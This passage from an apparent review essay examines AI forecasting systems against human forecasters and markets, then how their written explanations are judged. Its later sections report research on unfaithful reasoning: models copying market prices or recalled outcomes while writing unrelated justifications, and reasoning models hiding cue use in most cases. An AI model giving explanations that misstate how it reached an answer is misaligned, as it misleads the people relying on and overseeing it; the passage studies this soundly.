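Good Judgment replies that the distinction is less clear than that. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can rely heavily on sports statistics for the first and climate records for the second. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new risks and political situations for which there is little data.

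Finding a good base rate is still part of forecasting, and a system that does it faster than people has an advantage. The objection is about how far the result extends to other kinds of questions. A tie on ForecastBench is good evidence about questions like the ones it contains, and software generated half of those from tables of numbers.

### Copying the market price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly repeated the market price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and the median difference was half a percentage point. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

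Cassi's system also uses the market price. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models make forecasts, which another model combines. If the combined forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may change it. In the version from late 2025, this review improved the score by almost 0.01. Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices.

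A forecaster without a language model is a fair baseline for these systems. Murphy built one to test his own system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). This baseline repeats the market price for market questions and, for dataset questions, gives the base rate for that kind of question.

BLF is a language model that works in up to ten steps. At each step it writes a short structured note with its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. Then it searches, reads a page, looks up data or submits its forecast. The system combines the forecasts of several independent runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the note to the same procedure raised the overall Brier Index by 3.0 points, and the forecasts of different runs agreed much more closely. The note made no clear difference with GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why.

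He tested the systems on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025. The table shows how many Brier Index points each system scored above or below the simple forecaster on the same questions. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| System | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | +2.3 | +4.5* | +3.4* |
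| Cassi | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (October only) | −1.9 | +4.7* | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B (November only) | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

None of the four clearly beat the price on market questions. BLF's gain there came entirely from the November round, and with only 200 market questions in total, it could be luck. Cassi and Grok were near the top of the leaderboard at the time, but a program that copies prices and looks up base rates did about as well overall. BLF did better, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the other systems forecast live in 2025, while Murphy ran BLF afterwards with a newer model and a filtered search. A check found later information in about 1.5% of the search results that passed the filter.

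These results are about the systems of late 2025. Cassi has improved its system since, and Dominus's analysis covers the newer version. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's May 2026 entry and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without that correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. If the figures hold up, copying the market price can't fully explain Cassi's score, because a pure copier would at best have matched the price. But half the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which left little room to improve on it.

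The superforecasters used the price as well. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

Good Judgment cites another test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, but according to its written reasons for one decision, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market's probability was in the low 90s. This example proves very little, because if the market was at 93%, its Brier penalty was only 0.005, and a forecast of 100% would have been a serious mistake if the cut hadn't come.

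### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In February 2026, Metaculus launched FutureEval, which hosts these tournaments, along with a leaderboard of AI models and a record of human forecasts for comparison (Metaculus, 2026). At the launch, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its community by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters by the middle of 2027. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their track records and for how clearly they explain their reasoning.

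*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results of the spring tournament, which ran from January to April 2026. The AI systems, or bots, answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see what the Pros had written. Because the Pros could confer, Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone doesn't apply here.

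Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It picked the bots by their results on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the teams is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If a strike happens at Arvenna and the bots gave it 0.72 while the Pros gave it 0.80, the bots score −10.5. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well.

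| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, and its interval is derived from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. On a typical question where the Pros gave the right outcome a probability of 80%, the bots would have given it about 65% in the spring of 2025 and 79% a year later. The bots had not improved steadily before that, since their score was lower in the first half of 2025 than in 2024. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to be meaningful.

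In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team were equally likely to win any question, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred. So the Pros probably had a small advantage on the typical question, and the bots made up for it in the average on a minority of questions where the Pros were further off.

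Individual human forecasters still ranked ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten Pros placed above every bot in the spring, and Pros took the top four places in the summer. The spring ranking slightly understates how well the bots did because it uses total points, so a bot that leaves questions unanswered ranks lower. Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average score would have put it fifth.

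Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros had led in every tournament by a large margin. The 2026 results no longer support that, but they don't support a claim that AI is now better either. They also make the ForecastBench result more believable, because a direct comparison with a different group of experts produced nearly the same result.

### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People came third and fourth.

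This is weaker evidence than the FutureEval tournaments, even though it sounds more decisive. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests, although the forecaster who wrote it works with the AI company Preseen and so has a reason to talk them up. The people in the Cup competed for shares of a $5,000 prize, while a program can research every question at any hour. The top places in a large field depend partly on luck. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer one. Metaculus (2026) is running the next Cup until January 1, 2027.

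Some companies cite trading profits as evidence of accuracy. FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi reportedly grew by 6% from $100,000 between June and September. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Profit has general problems as a score, and these results may also be unrepresentative because traders who lost money have less reason to talk to journalists.

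### Purpose-built systems and plain models

The systems that rival expert forecasters typically consist of a commercial model inside a program that leads it through a long research process, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Most are not the chatbots that people use every day. The author asked FutureSearch's system how likely the US rate of respiratory infections like colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had read 16 websites and started three copies of a model to work on parts of the question. After five minutes, it answered 7%.

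Metaculus runs simpler bots for comparison. They all use the same prompt of about 30 lines, which includes a summary of recent news. The model is instructed to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and then to give a probability. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers. The bots search for information, unlike the models on ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard, but they have no elaborate research process.

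The best of Metaculus's simple bots came first in the first tournament of 2025 and second of 96 in the next. It dropped to 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, when it used GPT-5.1. Metaculus takes this drop as a sign that models have become better at using the research programs around them. Part of the reason may also be that other entrants could switch to newer models during the tournament, while Metaculus's bots couldn't. Of the top ten entrants who answered a survey, nine had used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts.

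The choice of model and the time it spends reasoning clearly affect accuracy. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version with more reasoning did better in all eight pairs. Changing the search provider made no clear difference. Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, while the team of the best ten scored −0.3.

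Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that plain models are about six months behind purpose-built systems and will match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The estimate is plausible, but it starts from the claim that the best systems already equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the evidence that they equal them is stronger than the evidence that they beat them.

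### Where accuracy falls

There is little good data on which subjects AI systems forecast poorly. Many respondents in the institute's February survey thought that AI does well on weather, sports and finance and poorly on geopolitics, where data are scarce and context matters more. Search lowered the average score on Wang and colleagues' handful of geopolitics questions, which also suggests that AI has difficulty with the subject.

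The form of the question may also matter. In the spring tournament, the bot team did better than the Pros on questions that ask for a number, with an average score of 3.5, but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). Metaculus warns against reading much into these differences because the groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Bots may also have had a technical advantage on numeric questions because they can submit forecasts with sharp peaks at whole numbers, while people have to draw theirs by clicking on a screen. Where Metaculus noticed this advantage, it changed the question format to remove it.

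Even less is known about long-range forecasts. Spring's FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and Murphy's dataset questions resolved after 7, 30 or 90 days. ForecastBench's longest-range questions won't resolve for years. This gap matters because long-range accuracy is a large part of what sets superforecasters apart. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. Nobody has shown the same for an AI system, and the 7% forecast about colds can't be checked until 2040.

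The clearest known weakness of language models is conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, for example whether the dockworkers of Arvenna will strike if the state mediator resigns. People choosing a policy usually need answers to such questions. Astral Codex Ten, reporting conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that the institute ran a test in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people it spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a new test.

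A test of conditional forecasts needs many questions, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a one-in-five chance, researchers would have to ask about 1,750 questions to get the 350 or so scored ones needed to detect an advantage of 0.02.

Researchers can check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another without waiting for outcomes, although consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.2 that the mediator resigns, 0.6 that there is a strike if the mediator resigns, and 0.2 that there is a strike if the mediator stays. Its overall probability of a strike should then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. If it answers 0.5 when asked about the strike directly, at least one of the four probabilities is wrong.

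Even an accurate conditional forecast isn't a causal one. The mediator might resign because the talks are going badly, so the port authority couldn't tell from a conditional probability of 0.6 whether persuading the mediator to stay would prevent a strike.

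## How the quality of an explanation is judged

The Brier score does not measure the quality of the reasons given for a forecast. Researchers have judged those reasons by having people and language models rate them, or by comparing them with what later turned out to matter. These methods often give different results, partly because an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another.

### Four standards for one explanation

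An explanation can meet four separate standards: its facts are true, its evidence is relevant to the outcome, its argument supports the stated probability, and readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg call the last of these plausibility.

Suppose a model answers the Arvenna question on March 13. It gives the strike a probability of 0.9, with this explanation:

> The union turned down a 3 percent offer on March 3, and 88 percent of its members voted on March 7 to authorize a strike. Six hours of talks on March 12 ended without a deal. The dockworkers will walk out only if the talks on March 17 fail too.

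The explanation doesn't support a forecast of 0.9, although its facts about the offer, the vote and the talks are true and relevant to whether there will be a strike. If the dockworkers strike only when the talks fail, a strike can't be more likely than failure, and the explanation gives no reason to think that failure is at least 90% likely. Many readers would still find it convincing, because it is precise and all its evidence favors a strike.

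If the explanation cited 98 percent instead of 88, it would contain a false fact but be just as convincing. If it cited the year the port opened instead of the vote, its facts would still be true, but one would be irrelevant. A forecast of 0.1 whose only reason is that few strike votes lead to a walkout within two weeks might be well supported, if that claim is true, and still not impress readers.

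None of the four standards depends on whether the dockworkers strike. An explanation could also meet all four without being faithful, because the model may have reached its probability in some other way.

### Letting a language model grade the reasoning

The cheapest way to grade thousands of explanations is to have another language model do it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in Prophet Arena, a live test with questions from Kalshi. For each event, a search program collects recent news and market prices, and every model receives the same material. The models return probabilities and a short explanation. Since they don't search for themselves, differences between their explanations reflect how they use evidence rather than how well they find it.

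The judge scores the reasoning on five dimensions. GPT-5 averages 3.88 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 2.68. GPT-5 also forecasts better, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.219 on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. But two models are too few to tell whether better reasoning leads to better forecasts. The models also see the market price, which has a Brier score of 0.187 by itself, so some of their accuracy may come from copying it.

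Yang and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings of 170 predictions. Agreement in such a check is a good reason to use the judge in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can tell good explanations from bad ones by the same model. If the judge and the raters both score GPT-5's rationales higher than Llama's, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about which of GPT-5's rationales are better.

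Checking a judge against human ratings also relies on those ratings being correct. If people prefer long explanations, a judge that agrees with them will too. To find out whether the ratings reflect anything beyond persuasiveness, researchers have to compare them with outcomes.

### What predicts accuracy and what people reward

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with forecasts by people in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They used 55,463 forecasts on yes-or-no questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast had a written rationale of at least ten words, and half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

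They turned each rationale into a single number in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the question, the forecast and the rationale, and scores sixty reasoning patterns as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The patterns include using statistics from past cases, relying on gut feeling and oversimplifying.
2. The researchers drop ten patterns that hardly ever occur.
3. A regression finds the weights for the remaining patterns that best predict accuracy, setting many of them to zero. The weighted sum is the composite score, which they test on rationales that were not used to fit the weights.

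Karvetski and colleagues call the patterns Explanation Quality Markers, but the composite predicts accuracy, mainly from the text, which is narrower than measuring quality. GPT-4o received no sources, so it could judge whether a rationale relied on facts but could hardly check those facts. For single forecasts, agreement between the rationale and the probability had the largest positive weight, and this is close to the standard that the 0.9 forecast for Arvenna failed. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight.

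The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier penalty with that of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question. For a forecaster, they averaged standardized scores over a season. They compared the composite with older methods of text analysis, which count words in psychological categories, estimate how complex the argument is and detect comparisons with past cases. They also compared it with human ratings, and then applied it without refitting to a separate forecasting study from 2025. These are the correlations with accuracy:

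| Data | Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | Composite | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Whole tournament | Older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Rationales that people rated | Composite | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Rationales that people rated | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study | Composite | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2025 study | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o may have known how the tournament's questions turned out and given lower scores to the reasoning behind wrong forecasts. The 2025 study used questions that resolved well after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and the correlations were only slightly lower, so knowing the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

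In the tournament, the raters were other forecasters who had answered the same questions. They scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for usefulness and strongly favored longer ones. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the ratings but hardly at all with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Raters also disagreed a good deal, with an average kappa of 0.24. If Prophet Arena's raters had similar tastes, a judge that matched them would also reward length.

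The comparison with the composite was not quite fair to the human raters, because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the rationale supported the forecast, which was the most useful positive sign. In the 2025 study, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did. The composite more consistently outperforms human ratings at predicting how accurate a forecaster is, although its advantage in the tournament's rated sample of 141 forecasters could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.097).

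### What a correlation of 0.19 says about one forecast

A correlation of 0.19 means that the composite accounts for about 3.6% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts (0.19² = 0.036). If both measures roughly followed a bell curve, the forecast with the higher composite would be the more accurate of two random forecasts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two random forecasters and a correlation of 0.51, the figure would be about 67%. The 56% and 67% are approximate because real accuracy scores don't follow a bell curve closely.

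A high score is therefore very weak evidence that a particular forecast is good, though a low score is more informative. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on the Brier scale and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The score can help screen out careless forecasts, but it can't identify the best ones. Selecting the best-explained forecasts on each question also did little to improve the crowd's median.

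The correlation is low partly because single outcomes are noisy. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, compared with 0.16 for the composite in the same test. Over a whole season, where much of the noise averages out, past accuracy was a better predictor than the composite (0.70 against 0.55). A correlation of 0.19 between single explanations and single outcomes therefore doesn't show that reasoning hardly matters.

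The correlation also doesn't show that better reasoning caused better forecasts, since careful forecasters may both write better rationales and follow the news more closely. These results may not carry over to language models. A model can write a fluent explanation for almost any probability, so the qualities that suggest a person forecast carefully may not indicate that a model's forecast is good.

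### Comparing the reasons with what mattered later

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compares an explanation with a reconstruction of how the outcome came about, rather than rating how the explanation reads. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 based on news articles. The model answers as of a past date, normally halfway between the question's start and its resolution, and a filter hides all later articles and events. The model submits a forecast, its sources and, in some setups, a graph of dated events with arrows showing the proposed effects of one event on another.

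Chi and colleagues score the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately. For the outcome, they report the share of correct answers, along with Brier and log scores. The other two main scores are

source precision = sources used that are also in the reconstruction / all sources used

key-event recall = key events that appear in the model's graph / 5

A model that uses eight sources, five of which are in the reconstruction, has a source precision of 62.5%. If its graph contains one of the five key events, its recall of key events is 20%.

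The reconstruction, called a hindsight graph, is built after the question resolves:

1. A language-model agent collects articles and writes an account of what led to the outcome.
2. A second agent turns the account into a graph of dated events joined by causal arrows. The graph needs more than ten events, at least 20 articles and a chain of at least three steps leading to the outcome. If it falls short, the agent adds intermediate causes and tries again.
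3. For each event that affected the outcome directly, the agent estimates the size of the effect and its confidence in that estimate, both between 0 and 1. It multiplies the two to get an impact score.
4. The five events with the highest impact become the key events.

An event in the forecasting model's graph counts as a match if its wording is similar enough to the key event's and its date is within seven days. Matching by wording has some of the same problems as comparing a text to a reference explanation. A method that recognizes paraphrases better raised recall from 9.8% to 14.2% in the setup with archive search and a graph.

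The reconstructions also contain errors. Human reviewers checked 492 events and accepted 336 of them, or 68%. They found factual errors in another 113, including 26 events that appeared to be made up, and left 43 undecided. The agent must keep adding events until it has enough, which may contribute to these errors. The reviewers did not check every causal arrow or impact score, although the impact scores determine which events count as key.

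### How far accuracy and reasoning scores come apart

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out for each model any question that opened before its knowledge cutoff. The averages cover 525 model-question pairs.

| Setup | Correct answers | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% | – | – |
| No search, with a graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
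| Archive search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Archive search, with a graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web search, with a graph | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Searching the archive raised accuracy by about ten points. When the models also drew a graph of the causes, all six were less accurate than they were with search alone. Their Brier scores were also worse, though only barely for GPT-5.4.

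Chi and colleagues doubled the recall of key events from 4.9% to 9.8% by adding search to a setup that already had a graph. They conclude that drawing a graph improves recall, but this gain is evidence for search. Their figures don't establish a benefit from the graph, because the setup with search alone has no recall score to compare with.

The results with live web search show most clearly that higher accuracy doesn't always mean better reasoning. The questions had already resolved, so a model could look up the answer. It was right 89% of the time, the highest accuracy in the table, but its recall of key events was lower than with the archive one day before resolution.

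Within a setup, explanation scores are also only loosely related to whether the forecast was right. With archive search and a graph, models recalled an average of 0.54 of the five key events (10.8%) when they were right and 0.40 (8.0%) when they were wrong. Source precision differed more, at 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for wrong ones, but with search alone it was nearly the same (63.7% and 61.5%). DeepSeek V4 Flash had slightly higher source precision when it was wrong, though it gave only 21 wrong answers in that setup.

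Chi and colleagues interpret the results to mean that models often find the right evidence but fail to turn it into a good probability. The results can't rule out a problem with the measure instead. Recall is so low in every setup that it can differ only slightly between correct and wrong forecasts, and a reference with many errors would also weaken any real relationship.

### Is it fair to judge a forecast by hindsight?

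The definition of key events in WorldReasoner doesn't exclude events from after the forecast date, so a model can miss some even if it cites all the important evidence available. Suppose the dockworkers of Arvenna do strike on March 20, and the five key events are the vote on March 7, the failed meeting on March 12, the collapse of the talks on March 17, a strike notice on March 18 and the rejection of a last offer on March 19. A model that answers on March 13 can cite only the first two, for a recall of 40%, unless it also predicts the later events. Including later events probably helps to explain why recall is so low and why it rises just before resolution.

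The reference also depends on which outcome occurred. If there had been no strike, the key events might have been the request for a mediator and the agreement to meet again. The same explanation from March 13 would then get a different score, although its reasoning was no better or worse. Like PROPHET's choice of articles, the reconstruction can leave out good reasons for expecting the opposite outcome. In the hindsight graph for one question about the Starship rocket, all 17 events support the outcome that occurred.

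The timing problem affects source precision less, because this measure counts only sources that the model used. But it still penalizes a model for reading a sensible article that the reconstruction left out.

Chi and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They say that the hindsight graphs are not perfect causal ground truth, and that the scores measure agreement with hindsight and don't prove that the causal reasoning is valid. They also compare the graphs with price movements on Polymarket, which could help answer the objection because price movements show what traders thought important at the time.

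On 81 questions where the price moved enough, the events' combined direction matched the overall price change 75% of the time. This is weak support, because a price moves toward 0 or 1 as the outcome becomes clear, and the graph was built to explain that same outcome. Comparing individual events with price changes around the same time is more informative. Their directions matched in 59.7% of 278 cases, but even random pairs would probably match more than 50% of the time, since both tend to lean toward the final outcome. Chi and colleagues point out that traders often anticipate news or react to several things at once. In their Nvidia example, the price was already high before most of the events in the graph had happened, so traders must have had other reasons for their confidence.

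The objection is therefore valid for key-event recall. A fairer reference would include only events from before the forecast date, ranked by people who don't know the outcome. Building it would be slower and more expensive, but an explanation would then get the same score whether or not the dockworkers went on strike.

### Counting what explanations mention

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and examines what kinds of evidence the explanations mention. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff, with and without web search. The researchers used a list of keywords and a language model to label 1,456 of the models' rationales by topic, such as injuries or betting odds, and had people check 196 of them. The models wrote these rationales about 24 hours before the matches, in response to one of the study's two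 prompts.

Access to search changed the explanations a great deal:

| What the rationale contains | Change with search, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recent form | +68.0 |
| Markets or betting odds | +60.2 |
| Injuries or lineups | +53.0 |
| Generic claims without support | −18.1 |

Search improved the forecasts much less, lowering the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, or by about 4%. Schröder and colleagues calculate this score by adding the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so it runs from 0 to 2, and giving each result a probability of one third scores 0.667. A reader who judged the forecasts by their explanations would probably expect a larger improvement. The models didn't always use search when they had it, and one searched in fewer than half of its forecasts.

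Schröder and colleagues state that their labels describe the text and don't show whether a claim is true, whether the model used the source or how it reasoned, and that the explanations can't establish which information influenced a forecast. For example, a model could copy its probabilities from the bookmakers and then write about injuries and recent form. Forecasting about two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro with search had an average Brier score of 0.497, close to the 0.498 of the bookmakers' closing odds. Either copying the odds or analysing the teams well independently could produce that result.

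## Why a correct forecast does not show that the explanation is real

Any correct forecast leaves the same question open as Gemini's World Cup forecasts did, which is how the model arrived at it. If the dockworkers of Arvenna don't strike on March 20, a model that answered 0.3 favored the right outcome, yet the reasons it gave may have played no part in producing the 0.3. The argument has three premises:

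1. Whether a forecast is correct, and how well it scores, depends only on the stated probability and the outcome.
2. A model can reach the same probability in several ways.
3. The explanation is further text that the model writes, and it need not describe the way the model took.

A correct forecast can therefore come with either an accurate explanation of how the model reached it or an invented one. The first premise is true by definition, since neither the Brier score nor the log score takes reasons into account. The other two premises are claims about how models behave, so they need evidence.

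### Four ways to reach 0.3

Suppose the prompt for the Arvenna question also shows a market price of 0.3. A model could arrive at 0.3 in any of these ways:

- **Memory.** Its honest forecast would be 0.6, but it half remembers that there was no strike and gives that memory equal weight, which brings the forecast down to 0.3.
- **Base rate.** It has learned that about three in ten strike votes lead to a walkout within two weeks.
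- **Copying.** It repeats the market price.
- **Inference.** It weighs the lopsided vote against the mediation.

In every case it can then write the same three sentences about the vote and the mediator, and its Brier penalty is the same. To find out which route the model took, someone has to change the prompt and ask again:

| What produced the 0.3 | Delete the mediation | Raise the market price | Rename the port and the union |
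|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Little change | Little change | Forecast changes |
| Base rate | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Copying | Little change | Forecast rises | Little change |
| Inference | Forecast rises | Little change | Little change |

In real forecasts, a model can mix these routes and may recognize a famous event under another name. But there is good evidence that models use the routes that don't involve inference. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated market prices on ForecastBench, and in Li and colleagues' test of simulated ignorance, the reasoning models wrote the cleanest texts but showed the strongest signs of remembering outcomes.

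Sarfati and colleagues found another shortcut in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the small forecasting model they also used to study calibration. The model receives a few news articles with each question. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Picking the most likely name from the articles is a sensible method, but the model's success on a question may depend more on the search program that found the articles than on its reasoning.

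Some systems are designed so that the explanation can leave out something that affects the forecast. The AIA Forecaster averages the forecasts from ten runs, each of which writes its own reasons. A fixed formula then adjusts the average, for example from 0.3 to 0.19, so none of the ten explanations can account for the final forecast. GETER's graph token can also change a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

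### How little one outcome says

Suppose one forecaster gives the strike a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.6, and the strike happens. That outcome was 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the first forecast was right as if the second was. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now put the chance that 0.9 was right at 60%, up from 50%. If there had been no strike, that outcome would have been 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely if the second forecast was right.

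Explanations are even harder than forecasts to tell apart by the outcome. Suppose two models both forecast a 0.3 probability of a strike at a port, one because unions often use strike votes to strengthen their bargaining position and the other because the port has never had a strike. Since the forecasts are identical, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not a strike happens, and the outcome can't favor either explanation.

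Later events can show that a claim in an explanation was right, such as a claim that the talks on March 17 would succeed. But a model could have made that claim and still copied its forecast probability from a prediction market.

A wrong forecast doesn't show that the reasoning was bad, either. The evidence on March 12 may have pointed to a settlement, and a dispute on March 18 may then have caused a strike that nobody could have foreseen. An explanation can also be faithful when the reasoning is bad. If a model forecasts a strike because the port's name begins with A, and gives exactly that as its reason, its explanation is faithful.

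### Faithfulness as a claim about causes

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reports the reasoning that led to the output, so calling an explanation faithful is a claim about causes. An explanation that cites the strike vote implies that the forecast would have been different without the vote. A fully faithful explanation cites only reasons that affected the forecast and leaves out no important ones.

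*Position* (2026) describes a test of the first condition. Researchers edit the prompt to change the factors that the model called decisive, then check whether its answer changes as the explanation implies. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test the second condition on language models that compare summaries. They change only the labels saying what kind of system wrote each summary. If the verdict changes, the labels influenced it, and an explanation that mentions only the text has left out a cause. They report that misleading labels substantially affected the models' judgments and explanations.

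This approach goes back to 2023. According to Tapwal and colleagues, Turpin and others (2023) showed that language models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt without mentioning them in the chain of thought. Lanham and others (2023) cut the reasoning text short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it to measure how much the answer depended on it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and others (2025) repeated the hidden-cue test on newer reasoning models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that these models revealed using a cue in only 1% to 20% of cases.

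The same paper cites a 2026 study of 12 open models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the scores better than model size did. The paper also cites evidence that training a model only on whether its answers are right can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. These results come mostly from tasks with known answers, so they don't measure faithfulness in forecasting. Li and colleagues point out that forecasts are also harder to audit. A reader can check each step of a mathematical argument, but there is no single correct way to arrive at a probability.

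### Taking away one article

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues published tests of this kind on forecasts. The first used Eternis-Forecaster 8B and worked as follows:

1. They took 354 questions that came with news articles and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts with and without a particular article.
2. The model answered each prompt three times. They averaged its stated confidence and measured how much the average changed when the article was missing.
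3. They measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed. Since the wording also varies between runs of the same prompt, they subtracted that ordinary variation.

If the reasoning were faithful, removing an influential article should usually change the reasoning more than removing an unimportant one. But the rank correlation between the change in confidence and the change in wording was only 0.215. Confidence moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. For example, removing the report of mediation from the Arvenna text might raise the forecast from 0.3 to 0.4 while the reasons stay much the same.

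Some of the 107 cases may be noise. Sarfati and colleagues list a check that the changes in confidence exceed ordinary variation between runs, but they report no result for it. Each average uses only three answers per prompt. If the stated confidence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.066, two such averages will differ by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time even if the article has no effect. The 460 pairs are also 35% of the total. The actual variation may be smaller, but without knowing it, nobody can tell how many of the 460 articles influenced the forecast.

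If removing an article had no effect on the reasoning, about half of the pairs should fall below the level of ordinary variation. Only 23% did, so removing the article usually changed the text, and noise can't explain all of the differences. The paper doesn't give the share of unchanged texts among the 843 pairs where the confidence hardly moved, which would be a useful comparison.

The measure of wording is also crude. It averages word overlap and character-sequence similarity, so "the vote makes a strike likely" and "the vote makes a strike unlikely" count as nearly the same, while a paraphrase counts as a large change. Sarfati and colleagues also recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the removed article, which would be a more direct test, but they don't report the results.

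An explanation isn't always unfaithful if it stays the same when the model's confidence really changes. Suppose two articles report the strike vote at Arvenna. If one is removed, the model may be slightly less confident that the report is true but still give the vote as its reason, which makes the explanation incomplete at worst.

The test can also miss an article's influence, because the "probability" it uses is the model's confidence in its own short answer, whatever that answer is. If removing an article changes the answer from one court to another but the confidence stays at 0.6, the measured change is zero.

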